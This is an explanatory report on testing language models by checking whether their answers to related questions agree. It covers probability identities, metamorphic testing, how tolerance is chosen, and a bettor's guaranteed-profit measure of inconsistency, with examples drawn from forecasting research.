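# Internal consistency as a test of language-model reasoning

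## What does it mean to test a model's answers against each other?

An internal consistency test evaluates a language model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, by comparing its answers with one another instead of with an answer key. The tester chooses questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, asks the model each question separately, and checks whether its answers are related in that way. This makes the method useful where no answer key exists, as with forecasts of events years away or the prices at which a model would trade one thing for another.

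Suppose a model gives the Democratic Party a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election and, in reply to a separate question, gives the Republican Party 60% as well. This example comes from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024). Only one party can win, so the two chances can't add up to more than 100%, and at least one answer must be too high. We can tell this before anyone has voted, although we can't tell which answers are too high. A bettor could profit from the error by selling the model two tickets at 60 cents each, one that pays a dollar if the Democrats win and one that pays a dollar if the Republicans win. The bettor would take in $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

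### The general rule

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this kind of reasoning into a definition. They wanted a way to catch mistakes in systems that outperform people (chess engines were one of their test cases), where no human can supply the right answer. Write f for the model, x₁, x₂ and so on for the questions, and f(x₁) for the model's answer to x₁. Let P be a relation among questions that a person can verify, and Q a relation among answers, chosen so that whenever P holds among the questions, Q must hold among their true answers, whatever those are. The model is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all questions,

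P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

In the election case, P is "these questions ask about outcomes that cannot both happen" and Q is "the two probabilities add up to at most 1". When questions satisfy P, their true answers satisfy Q, so if the model's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong.

When the answer is a probability, it may be unclear what counts as the "true answer". Paleka and colleagues require the rule to hold for every possible outcome of the events and for the forecasts of any correct model of the world. If two events cannot both happen, their results (1 for "happened", 0 for "did not") can be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0 and 0. Each pair adds up to at most 1, and so does any weighted average of the pairs. The test therefore works without a settled view of what makes a probability correct.

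One counterexample is enough to show that a model is inconsistent, but passing any finite number of tests doesn't prove that it is consistent. Fluri and colleagues warn that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs". A violation also reveals a mistake only if the relation P correctly describes how the answers should fit together. If two questions look like opposites but leave room for a third possibility, the model may have answered both correctly.

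### When the relation is an equation

Many of the most useful relations are equalities. P(A) means the probability of event A, so P(A) = 0.6 gives A a 60% chance, and P(B | A) means the probability of B given that A happens. (The literature also uses P for the relation above, which is unrelated.) Fluri and colleagues asked models "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?" and, separately, whether the share would be half or less. Exactly one of these will be true, so P(A) + P(not A) = 1. They also asked about the same event in several wordings, which should all get the same probability.

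Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) name these two kinds of equality in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*. A paraphrase test checks an *invariance*, meaning that a change g to the question should leave the answer unchanged, f(g(x)) = f(x). A negation test fits their definition of an *equivariance*, meaning that a change to the question should produce a matching change in the answer, f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)). Here g turns the question into its opposite and g′ turns the probability p into 1 − p.

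Equations constrain a model's answers more tightly than inequalities do. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, so 51% and 99% both pass. But if it gives A a probability of 0.6, it must give not A exactly 0.4. The questions that enter one identity form a *question tuple*. The model's reply when asked for P(not A) is the *direct answer*, 1 − P(A) computed from its other reply is the *decomposition*, and the difference between them is the *residual*. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, a model gives 0.5 to Trump becoming president and 0.7 to someone else becoming president. The direct answer is 0.7 and the decomposition is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the residual is 0.2.

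A plain difference between probabilities can mislead, though. Paleka and colleagues compare the pair (0.5, 0.6) with the pair (0.89, 0.01), as answers for an event and its negation. Each pair misses a total of 1 by 0.1, yet the second looks far worse, because its first answer implies an 11% chance for the negation and its second gives 1%. *Log-odds*, defined as log(p / (1 − p)), give more weight to differences near 0 and 1. With natural logarithms, 0.5 has log-odds of 0 and 0.6 has log-odds of about 0.41, so the two estimates for the negation differ by about 0.41 in the first pair, compared with about 2.5 in the second. Negation is also simple to express in log-odds, since the log-odds of A and of not A must add up to zero.

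### An idea from software testing

The approach is older than language models. In software testing, an *oracle* is whatever determines whether a program's output is correct, such as a table of known results or a person able to check. Many programs have no practical oracle. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed testing such a program by deriving new inputs from one it has already handled and checking the outputs against each other.

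Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the shortest path through a network. In all but small networks, it is hard to confirm that the reported path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. And if the reported path passes through v, the shortest distance from x to v plus the shortest distance from v to y must equal the reported total. This second check compares a direct answer with its decomposition into partial answers. In a small network they constructed, a faulty program gave a distance of 34 between two points, and the reversed query and the two partial queries together revealed the fault.

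Comparing answers can reveal a fault even when the original answer is right. In another example, a program correctly solved three linear equations, but when two of the equations were swapped, it reported that there was no solution, although their order cannot affect the solution. Substituting the original answer back into the equations would not have revealed the fault, because that answer was right.

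Fluri and colleagues describe their method as metamorphic testing for questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge. Metamorphic testing is also useful when answers are merely expensive to collect. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, points out that a single relation can check the answers to any number of automatically generated tests, whereas an answer key needs a new label for each one. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni ran about 560,000 tests on three models, including GPT-4, using 36 relations. The models violated the relations in 18% of cases on average.

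The team examined 937 violations by hand and, as Terragni reports, judged about 62% to be genuine. The causes of false alarms included paraphrases that changed the meaning and answers that differed but were both acceptable. Numerical identities largely avoid the second problem, since nobody has to judge whether 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1, but they don't avoid the first, because a badly written negation still produces a false alarm.

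### What consistency is not

*Accuracy* compares an answer with the world. A model can be perfectly consistent and quite wrong, as in this invented set of answers about the capital of Australia:

| Statement | Model's probability |
|---|---|
| The capital is Sydney | 0.90 |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.08 |
| The capital is some other city | 0.02 |
| The capital is not Sydney | 0.10 |

These numbers are coherent, meaning they jointly obey the laws of probability. The first three add up to 1, the last is the sum of the two above it, and every residual is zero. The capital is Canberra, but none of these checks depends on that fact.

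The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.6 for something that happens scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. The confident answer about Sydney scores 0.81. A model that gives Canberra 0.97 and "not Canberra" 0.05 is inconsistent, with a residual of 0.02, but accurate, with Brier scores of 0.0009 and 0.0025 on the two questions. Experiments are needed to determine how closely consistency and accuracy are related in real models, which a later section discusses.

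*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition, which is that a fraction p of the predictions a model makes with confidence p are correct. A model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

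Calibration is a property of a whole collection of answers, so it does not guarantee that any particular answers agree. A forecaster that answers 0.7 to each of 100 questions, of which 70 come true, is calibrated. If it also answers 0.7 to the negation of each question, the two probabilities in every pair sum to 1.4 instead of 1, a residual of 0.4. It is also no longer calibrated, because only half of the events in the 200 questions come true, so its calibration depended on which questions the tester asked. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything passes every negation test and is calibrated on the same 200 questions, but its answers provide no information about them. However, it fails other consistency tests. The probability that A and B both happen must equal P(A) × P(B | A), but this forecaster answers 0.5 for all three, and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25.

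An internal consistency test compares a model's answers to different questions. It is easily confused with "self-consistency" because the names are similar. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses that term for a method of getting better answers. The model works through the same question many times, with some randomness in the wording of its reasoning, and the method takes the most common final answer. With 40 attempts per question, this raised the score of Google's PaLM model on a set of grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

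Voting removes random errors in individual attempts but leaves any consistent bias in place. If a model reaches the wrong answer in 60% of its attempts and the right one in 40%, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls plurality voting "a mode amplifier", meaning that it settles on whichever answer is most common. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often the majority answer is wrong on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. With 50 attempts per question, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement with itself in 77% of cases. In 48% of those, the majority answer was wrong.

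Other researchers use "self-consistency" in a sense much closer to the subject of this report. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) use it in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* to mean that no two of a system's statements contradict each other, and Pres and colleagues also apply it to relations between answers. A review by Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), *Consistency in Language Models*, found no commonly agreed definition of consistency. In this report, "internal consistency" means agreement among a model's own answers where theory requires them to agree, and the vote is called majority voting.

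### How one model comes to give two answers

Unlike a calculator that computes P(not A) by subtracting P(A) from 1, a language model can give probabilities for A and not A that don't add up to 1. This is partly because of how testers query it. They usually send questions through a programming interface, where each request is independent unless the sender arranges otherwise. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's interface as stateless by default, so a developer continues a conversation by resending the whole history with each request. A new request about not A therefore doesn't include the earlier answer about A. Testers prefer this because a model that could see its earlier answer could subtract it from 1, and the agreement would show little more than that it can subtract.

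A model's answers can also vary by chance. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A different draw early on can change the reasoning that follows and the final number, so the same question might produce 0.55 on one call and 0.62 on the next.

A setting called temperature controls how much the choice of token varies. At zero, the software takes the most probable token every time, but outputs can still differ between calls. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data on a graphics chip gives results identical to the last bit, so the chip's arithmetic is not inherently random. Its explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, is that providers process requests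 in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the batch size affects how the calculation is rounded. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the software picks.

In the one test where Fluri and colleagues checked, randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large disagreements (more than 0.2) between the model's answers to paraphrased questions. They estimated this by asking the model identical questions four times and comparing the spread in its answers with the gaps between paraphrases.

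Most of the gap must then come from the model's responses to different wordings, and ordinary training does little to close it directly. Pres and colleagues describe the simplest form of training as adjusting the model to maximise a sum of terms, log p(y | x), each measuring how probable the model makes one desired answer y to one input x. Reinforcement learning typically adds up rewards for single responses in a similar way. No term in either sum compares the answer about A with the answer about not A. Pres and colleagues accept that agreement may still emerge from enough varied data and a large enough model, since text about the world mostly describes one world. But that agreement would be a by-product, because nothing in the objective requires the probabilities a model states for an event and its opposite to add up to 1.

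## Which quantities must be equal, and how are the questions written?

Most of the equalities that testers use come from elementary probability, and counting shows why they hold. For example, let A be the United States passing a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, and let B be Canada adopting a nationwide AI policy before 2028, two events from a test by Paleka and colleagues. With made-up numbers, suppose A happens in 50 of 100 equally likely futures, B in 60 and both in 40. Then B happens without A in 20 futures, A without B in 10, and neither in 30.

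### The probability identities

| Kind of equality | Formula | Questions, each asked separately | In the 100 futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | P(A) = P(A, reworded) | Will the US pass the law? How likely is it that the law passes? | 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Will the US pass the law? Will the US fail to pass it? | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Either and both | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Will the US act? Will Canada? Will at least one of them? Will both? | 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.7 + 0.4 |
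| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Will the US act? Given that it does, will Canada? Will both? | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Total probability | P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A) | Will Canada act? Will the US? Will Canada, given that the US does? Given that it doesn't? | 0.6 = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 |

In the equation for "either" and "both", 50 + 60 counts the 40 shared futures twice. The other side also counts them twice, once among the 70 futures where at least one country acts and once on their own. P(B given A) is 0.8 because Canada acts in 40 of the 50 futures where the US acts. The law of total probability splits the futures where Canada acts into those where the US acts too and those where it doesn't.

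Paleka and colleagues use ten checks, seven of which are equations. The table leaves out two of these equations, which closely resemble the others: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(not A and B), and a version of the conditional rule for three events in a row. A later section covers the identities that apply to prices.

The rule for negation extends to any list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, since their probabilities must add up to 1. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) have Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 write, for each forecasting question, the opposite question and at least two "siblings" that, together with the original, cover every possible outcome without overlap.

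Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, derive several equalities from a single item. One task is to decide whether a text implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither, so exactly one of three labels applies. For each label, they ask whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. A tenth question asks which label applies. If the labels are X, Y and Z, "not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event, so their probabilities must be equal even though the wordings have little in common. The probability of X must also be the same in the yes/no and multiple-choice formats.

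### One item in full: the textile plant

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) applies the law of total probability to cases where the model has to infer one of the events from evidence. In one item, three invented news sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Of all sources, 65% are careful and are right 85% of the time, while the rest are careless and are right 55% of the time. Claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. Trokeil Staebras, which has no track record, and the Vigoum Gazette, which has a poor one, report that the plant will stay open. Braedrouth Triagiabraes, which has been right five times out of five, reports that it will close.

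Potash asks five questions about this item in five separate calls. The correct answers are:

- the probability that the plant closes: 0.307
- the probability that the Gazette is careful: 0.258
- the probability that the Gazette is careless: 0.742
- the probability that the plant closes, if a completely reliable check shows that the Gazette is careful: 0.114
- the probability that the plant closes, if the same check shows that the Gazette is careless: 0.374

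The figure of 0.114 comes from Bayes' rule, which weights each outcome by its prior probability and by how likely the reports would be if it were true. A source with no record is right with probability 0.65 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 0.55 = 0.745. Braedrouth's perfect record makes it about 94% likely to be careful, and therefore right about 83.3% of the time. If the plant closes, Staebras and the Gazette are wrong and Braedrouth is right, so the weight is 0.3 × 0.255 × 0.15 × 0.833 = 0.00956. If it stays open, the weight is 0.7 × 0.745 × 0.85 × 0.167 = 0.0740. The probability of closing is therefore 0.00956 / (0.00956 + 0.0740) = 0.114.

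The decomposition multiplies each answer about closing by the probability of the condition it assumes:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

This equals the direct answer, so the residual is zero. If a model gave the same four answers about the Gazette but put the chance of closing at 0.25 when asked directly, the residual would be about −0.28 in log-odds. The test uses only the model's own answers, so a model that wrongly rated the Gazette as 50% likely to be careful would pass if it kept the two conditional answers and gave 0.244 for closing, because 0.5 × 0.114 + 0.5 × 0.374 = 0.244. For the same reason, Potash can also use items that describe the sources only in words, such as "most sources are careful", and let the model supply the numbers.

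Potash keeps only items of this form where the two conditional answers differ by at least 0.10 to 0.15. If the plant were equally likely to close whether the Gazette was careful or careless, the decomposition would give the same result for any estimate of the Gazette's quality, and mistakes in that estimate would go unnoticed. Potash also drops items with probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9, because answers near 0 or 1 would agree almost automatically.

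### Substituting the model's own answer

Substitution works even when the answers aren't probabilities. In *Two Failures of Self-Consistency*, Chen and colleagues give the example of asking a model for the runtime of the best film of 2022 and, in a separate call, asking which film that was. If the model names *Everything Everywhere All At Once*, a third call asks for that film's runtime. The two runtimes should match, even though no answer key could settle which film was best.

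In symbols, let x be the smaller question, T(x) the larger question that contains it, and f the model. The requirement is

f(T(x)) = f(T(f(x))),

where the right-hand side puts the model's own answer in place of the smaller question. Chen and colleagues call this *compositional consistency*. They tested it on 400 random arithmetic expressions. For (2 × 3) + (6 / 2), they would ask for 2 × 3, insert the reply to get, say, 6 + (6 / 2), and compare the result with the answer to the original expression. A second task was to translate questions about US geography into database queries. There they checked whether the query for a phrase, such as "city with the most population", appeared inside the query for the whole question. In tests that ended in mid-2023, GPT-4 was consistent in fewer than 50% of the arithmetic cases and fewer than 65% of the geography ones.

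Those rates measure more than agreement, because Chen and colleagues also require the answer to the smaller question to be correct. Suppose a model says that 2 × 3 is 7, that 7 + 3 is 10, and that 2 × 3 + 3 is 10. Its answers agree with each other, but the definition counts the case as inconsistent. If the model instead says that 2 × 3 + 3 is 9, its answers conflict, but the definition counts the case as neither consistent nor inconsistent.

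*Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) drops the requirement of correctness and compares the final answers. One of its examples is "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?", which breaks down into when the war ended, who was President then, and who that President's wife was. The experiments use two-step questions, so each test takes three calls, one for the direct answer and one for each step.

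Chen and colleagues also define *hypothetical consistency* as a model's ability to predict its own output. They gave a model the start of a passage and asked which of five continuations it would write. One was its own, three came from other models and one was the original text, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The strongest GPT-3 model they tested picked its own continuation 26% to 31% of the time on Wikipedia passages. GPT-4, choosing from a different set of continuations, reached about 60% on six-word continuations of everyday dialogue. The multiple-choice format probably understates this ability, since a model would get no credit for writing out an equivalent continuation instead of choosing a letter.

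### From a list of questions to thousands of tests

Writing thousands of tuples by hand would be slow, so Paleka and colleagues automated the work, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. They collect base questions. Each has a title, a body that sets out exactly what counts as a yes, and a date. Some come from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and language models write others from news articles or lists of topics. Articles mostly report things that happened, so a model also changes key names and details to produce questions whose answer is no. GPT-4o then removes unclear questions. Of more than 500 questions from the forecasting sites, 242 survived.
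2. For tests that combine several base questions, a model scores 2,000 possible combinations from 0 to 10 for relevance, and the top 200 for each kind of test go forward. The instructions give Donald Trump's election and US economic growth as a sensible pair, and Trump's election and the men's deadlift record as a pointless one.
3. GPT-4o writes the new questions, such as "both" and "either". Each must contain all the details of the originals, because the forecaster won't see those. Ordinary code works out the dates, for example by taking the later of the two.
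4. A separate call to GPT-4o rejects tuples whose questions don't have the intended relation, such as a supposed negation with different criteria from the original.
5. The forecaster answers each question in its own call, and a program scores how well the answers fit together. One of its scores is how much a bettor could be sure of winning from the forecaster, which the next section explains.

Most of the forecasters were tested on 5,000 tuples, 500 for each of the ten checks. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reuses the tuples to compare an 8-billion-parameter model before and after training on forecasting.

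In this design, GPT-4o both writes and checks the questions, so it may miss its own misreadings. It was also one of the forecasters tested. Yuan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using different companies' models to write the questions and to answer them.

### When the test is at fault

A residual counts against the model only if the questions have the relation that the identity assumes, and they can fail to have it in several ways.

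The criteria for a question and its negation may not match exactly. One example question from Paleka and colleagues asks in its title whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030. Under the criteria in its body, a landing counts at any time up to December 31, 2030, but only if someone also goes outside on the surface. A tester who wrote the negation from the title alone might ask, "Will SpaceX fail to land anyone on Mars before 2030?" The answer to both questions would be yes if a crew landed and walked on Mars in June 2030, and no if a crew landed in 2029 but nobody ever left the ship. A careful forecaster's probabilities for the two questions therefore need not add up to 1.

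Paleka and colleagues rewrote the criteria for combined questions. They could have listed the original questions unchanged and added "both" or "either", but that unnatural format might have changed how models forecast. They add that only the newest models of the time could write matching criteria for combined questions.

The word "or" can also be misread. In their instructions to GPT-4o, they warn that "Will P happen or will Q happen?" sounds like a question about which one will happen, and they suggest a lettered list introduced by "either of the following". A reader may also take "or" to exclude the case where both happen. In the 100 futures above, that reading lowers P(A or B) from 0.7 to 0.3. The two sides of the identity are then 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 and 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which differ by 0.4, the probability that both events happen.

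A model can misread a conditional question in at least two ways. In the scheme that Paleka and colleagues use, "Given A, will B happen?" has no answer if A doesn't happen. A model that treats the answer as no in that case will report P(A and B), which is 0.4 in the example, instead of P(B given A), which is 0.8. A model can also mistake the condition for a cause. Potash has an item about 500 invented batteries from an older and a newer production line. Technicians used slow charging mostly on the newer line, whose batteries last longer anyway. Of the batteries they charged slowly, 59.8% kept more than 80% of their capacity. If they had charged all 500 slowly, the figure would have been 52.6%.

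The question "If a battery is charged slowly, how likely is it to keep its capacity?" can be read as asking for either the conditional probability, 59.8%, or the causal one, 52.6%. The conditional identity needs the 59.8%, because 68.2% of the batteries were charged slowly, and 0.682 × 0.598 = 0.408 is the share that were charged slowly and kept their capacity. A model that gives the causal answer gets 0.359 instead, and the test reports a gap of about 0.05 even though all the answers are defensible. Potash's wording avoids this ambiguity by specifying a battery picked at random from all 500 and charged slowly "regardless of whether it came from the older production line".

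Some tests depend on an assumption, which is not always stated. The instructions for checking tuples include the claim that if half of the world's people live in Asia in 2050, then Asia will have at least 3 billion residents. That follows only if the world population is at least 6 billion in 2050. The causal figure of 52.6% is right only if the production line is the only factor that affected both the charging method and the battery's life, which Potash states in the item. Li and colleagues tell the model in every question that exactly one of the three labels applies. Without that sentence, a model could reasonably give a label a higher probability in the multiple-choice format, where the label only has to fit better than the alternatives, than in the yes/no format.

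Substitution can lose information. If a model says that World War 2 ended in 1945, the next question becomes who was President in 1945. Both Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman held the office that year, so the chain may lead to the wrong First Lady even if each step is answered correctly. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), which tests models in a similar way, screened its questions for ambiguity and for answers that change over time.

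False alarms of this sort are common in tests that rewrite ordinary language. *LLMORPH* (2026), which summarises the large study of metamorphic relations by Cho and colleagues, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task. The most common cause was a faulty rewrite, such as when a step meant to add a harmless misspelling turned "capital of Chile" into "apitpul of Chile". By contrast, an exact relation such as x² = (−x)² can't produce a false alarm, because there is only one way to turn x into −x and one way to compare the results.

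Repeating a test doesn't reveal a bad question. Cho and colleagues reran the failed tests until each had ten runs. Of the false alarms caused by faulty rewrites, 46% failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the genuine faults. A repeated disagreement may therefore be caused by the question as easily as by the model, and someone has to read the questions to find out which.

### Getting a number out of the model

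The residual also depends on how the tester collects the answers. Testers usually ask each question in a separate call, but this precaution may not matter for every system. Li and colleagues tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. They sent it all ten questions about an item together, in shuffled order and with labels that gave no hint of how the questions were related. Its average negation residual was 0.064, the same as with separate calls. This result may not carry over to chatbots, which write their answers one after another, so earlier answers can affect later ones.

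The result of a consistency test can depend on how the tester measures the probability. Li and colleagues put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, and recorded both the probability it gave to "yes" as the first word of its reply and the probability it stated when asked for one. The probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 1. On average, the first-word probabilities added up to 0.74 and the stated ones to 1.05. The first-word measurement would suggest that the model is too reluctant to say yes, while the stated probabilities would suggest that it is too willing.

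Negations also need careful wording. Li and colleagues ask "Is it true that the label is not X?" because people can hear "Is the label not X?" as a hint that the label is X. For a set of medical questions labeled "yes", "no" and "maybe", they renamed the labels "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive" to avoid asking whether the label is "not no". They still can't fully separate wording from logic. Jev's probabilities for "not X" and "either Y or Z" differed by 0.060 on average, nearly as much as its negation residual, so some of that residual may come from sensitivity to phrasing.

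A fixed answer format makes replies easier to read, but it may interfere with the model's reasoning. Paleka and colleagues require a bare number between 0 and 1 from models that answer immediately. When a model reasons first, they let it write freely and have GPT-4o-mini pick out the final probability. Potash asks for a probability and nothing else, but some models add explanations that contain other numbers between 0 and 1, so a program that always took the last number would often pick the wrong one. Potash's program checks whether the last line contains only a probability. If it doesn't, the program checks the first line in the same way, and then looks for a phrase such as "final answer". These rules changed the recorded value for 125 of the 1,890 answers from Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, and Potash checked each change by hand.

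Rounding alone creates small residuals. To two decimal places, the correct answers about the textile plant are 0.26, 0.74, 0.11 and 0.37. These give a decomposition of 0.302, while the direct answer rounds to 0.31. Some models round much more coarsely. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B to state probabilities, 70% of its 960 answers were either 0.05 or 0.95.

Log-odds are infinite for answers of exactly 0 or 1. The usual solution is *clipping*, which replaces any answer beyond a chosen bound with the bound itself. Potash clips to the range from 0.01 to 0.99, which affects between 6.6% and 9.6% of each model's answers. The bound can strongly affect an individual residual. If the direct answer is 1 and the decomposition gives 0.9, the residual is 2.4 with a bound of 0.99 but only 0.75 with a bound of 0.95. When Li and colleagues raised their lower bound from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowered the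 upper one to match, the difference in average residual between Qwen3.8-27B and Jev shrank from 1.74 to 1.24. Potash also tried other bounds, and the study's conclusions stayed the same.

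## How far apart may two answers be before they count as inconsistent?

A model's answers rarely satisfy an identity exactly, so a tester has to choose a *tolerance*, the largest residual that still counts as agreement. The laws of probability don't supply one, because under those laws any nonzero residual is an error. The choice of tolerance can change the result as much as switching to a different model would.

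### Why not require exact agreement?

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, show what happens when the tolerance is close to zero. They trained *probes* on 12 open-weight language models instead of asking the models for probabilities. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input and estimates the probabilities that a statement is true, false or neither. "Neither" covered statements about invented things, such as a made-up city in a made-up country.

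They applied the probes to pairs of statements, P and x, and to the sentence "Given x, P". The three sets of probabilities fit together only if they satisfy four conditions, all of them inequalities. One condition is that "Given x, P" can't be more likely to be false than P is on its own. (This holds in the three-valued logic they use, where the conditional is neither true nor false if x is false.)

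The team tested almost 30 million pairs with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.206% of the pairs satisfied all four conditions. Yet most pairs were close. Making a typical pair coherent meant changing each probability by about 0.015 for statements about cities, 0.052 for medical treatments and 0.062 for word definitions. The medical probabilities were more than three times as far from coherence as the ones about cities, but with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ almost no pairs pass in either subject.

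Equations are even harder to satisfy exactly than inequalities. The probabilities that a model states in words sometimes add up to exactly 1, but mainly because the model rounds them, so a test that requires exact equality rewards less precise answers. Suppose a model's estimates for an event and its negation are 0.62 and 0.41. It passes if it rounds them to 0.6 and 0.4, but fails by 0.03 if it reports both decimal places, even though those answers are more informative.

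Requiring answers to match exactly penalises harmless variation. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that puts a candidate's chances at 48% on one run and 50% on another. They don't consider this a reason to dismiss the model as completely flawed.

### Choosing a unit

The simplest measure of a gap is the absolute difference between two probabilities. Fluri and colleagues used it for negations and paraphrases, and called any gap above 0.2 a "strong" violation. However, the measure gives a gap of 0.1 the same weight everywhere between 0 and 1.

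A single cut-off can also allow a larger discrepancy for one identity than for another. Bayes' rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), since both products are the probability that A and B both happen. For this check, Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of only 0.04 reached the cut-off of 0.2. GPT-4 exceeded the cut-off in 58.8% of the tests of Bayes' rule and 10.9% of the tests of negation, but part of that gap may come from the square root.

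The log-odds scale gives more weight to gaps near probabilities of 0 and 1. A large gap on this scale means that the two answers imply very different odds, even if both could be described as "almost certain" or both as "almost impossible".

Answers that aren't probabilities need a scale of their own. An error of $5 is large for a coffee and trivial for a car, so a tester might divide the residual by the price. But the result depends on which number the tester divides by. If a model values two cars at $20,000 and $20,100 but, when asked directly, puts the difference between them at $200, the residual is $100. That is about 0.5% of the price of either car, but 100% of the $100 difference between the two valuations.

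The usual unit may also be a poor measure of how much a difference matters. The chess engine Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Fluri and colleagues point out that scores of −200 and 200 mean a likely loss and a likely win, while 200 and 600 both mean a likely win, even though each pair is 400 centipawns apart. They therefore converted the scores into expected results before comparing them.

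### The bettor's guaranteed profit

Another measure of inconsistency is the amount a bettor could be sure of winning from the model. In the election example, one pair of tickets earned the bettor at least 20 cents. But if the model always paid the same price, the bettor could sell it any number of pairs, so even the smallest inconsistency would be worth an unlimited amount.

Paleka and colleagues solve this problem by treating the model's probabilities as the opening prices of a *market maker*, a trader who changes prices in response to bets. In their version, a bettor who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p earns ln p − ln p₀ dollars if the event happens and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − p₀) dollars if it doesn't. One of these amounts is negative, so any single bet can lose money, but a combination of bets can be free of risk if the opening prices are inconsistent.

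For negation, let a be the model's answer for P(A), and let b be the probability of A implied by its answer for P(not A), so b = 1 − P(not A). The bettor picks a probability p and moves the price of A to p and the price of not A to 1 − p. The total profit is then:

- if A happens, (ln p − ln a) + (ln p − ln b) = ln(p² / ab)
- if A doesn't happen, ln((1 − p)² / ((1 − a)(1 − b)))

Raising p increases the profit if A happens and reduces it if A doesn't. The bettor can only be sure of the smaller amount, which is largest when the two are equal. This happens at p = √(ab) / S, where

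S = √(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)).

Putting this p into either expression gives the guaranteed profit, V = −2 ln S.

For the answers 0.5 and 0.6, a is 0.5 and b is 0.4. S is √0.2 + √0.3 ≈ 0.995, so V is about 0.010. The bettor moves the price of A to about 0.45 and makes one cent whatever happens. For the answers 0.89 and 0.01, a is 0.89 and b is 0.99. S is √0.8811 + √0.0011 ≈ 0.972, so V is about 0.057. The sum of each pair of answers differs from 1 by 0.1, but the bettor makes more than five times as much from 0.89 and 0.01.

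The same formula works for two paraphrases, where a and b are the two answers. It also works for the conditional rule, where a is P(A and B) and b is P(A) × P(B given A). For more complicated identities, Paleka and colleagues find the profit numerically. Because the result is always an amount of money, they can add up results from different kinds of checks.

For small gaps, the profit grows roughly with the square of the gap. The answers 0.5 and 0.51 yield $0.0001, a hundredth of the profit from 0.5 and 0.6. A few large residuals can therefore dominate an average.

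Paleka and colleagues count a test as failed if the profit is at least 0.01. They chose this threshold to correspond to giving the two main US parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. The choice is a convention, as they acknowledge: "We have to pick some hyperparameter as an inconsistency threshold". A combined 105% would have put the threshold at about 0.0025, and 120% at about 0.04. With the threshold at 0.01, a model that gives A a 50% chance can give "not A" any chance from about 40% to 60% and pass. If it gives A a 95% chance, it has to give "not A" between about 1.6% and 10.2% to pass.

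### What the profit has to do with accuracy

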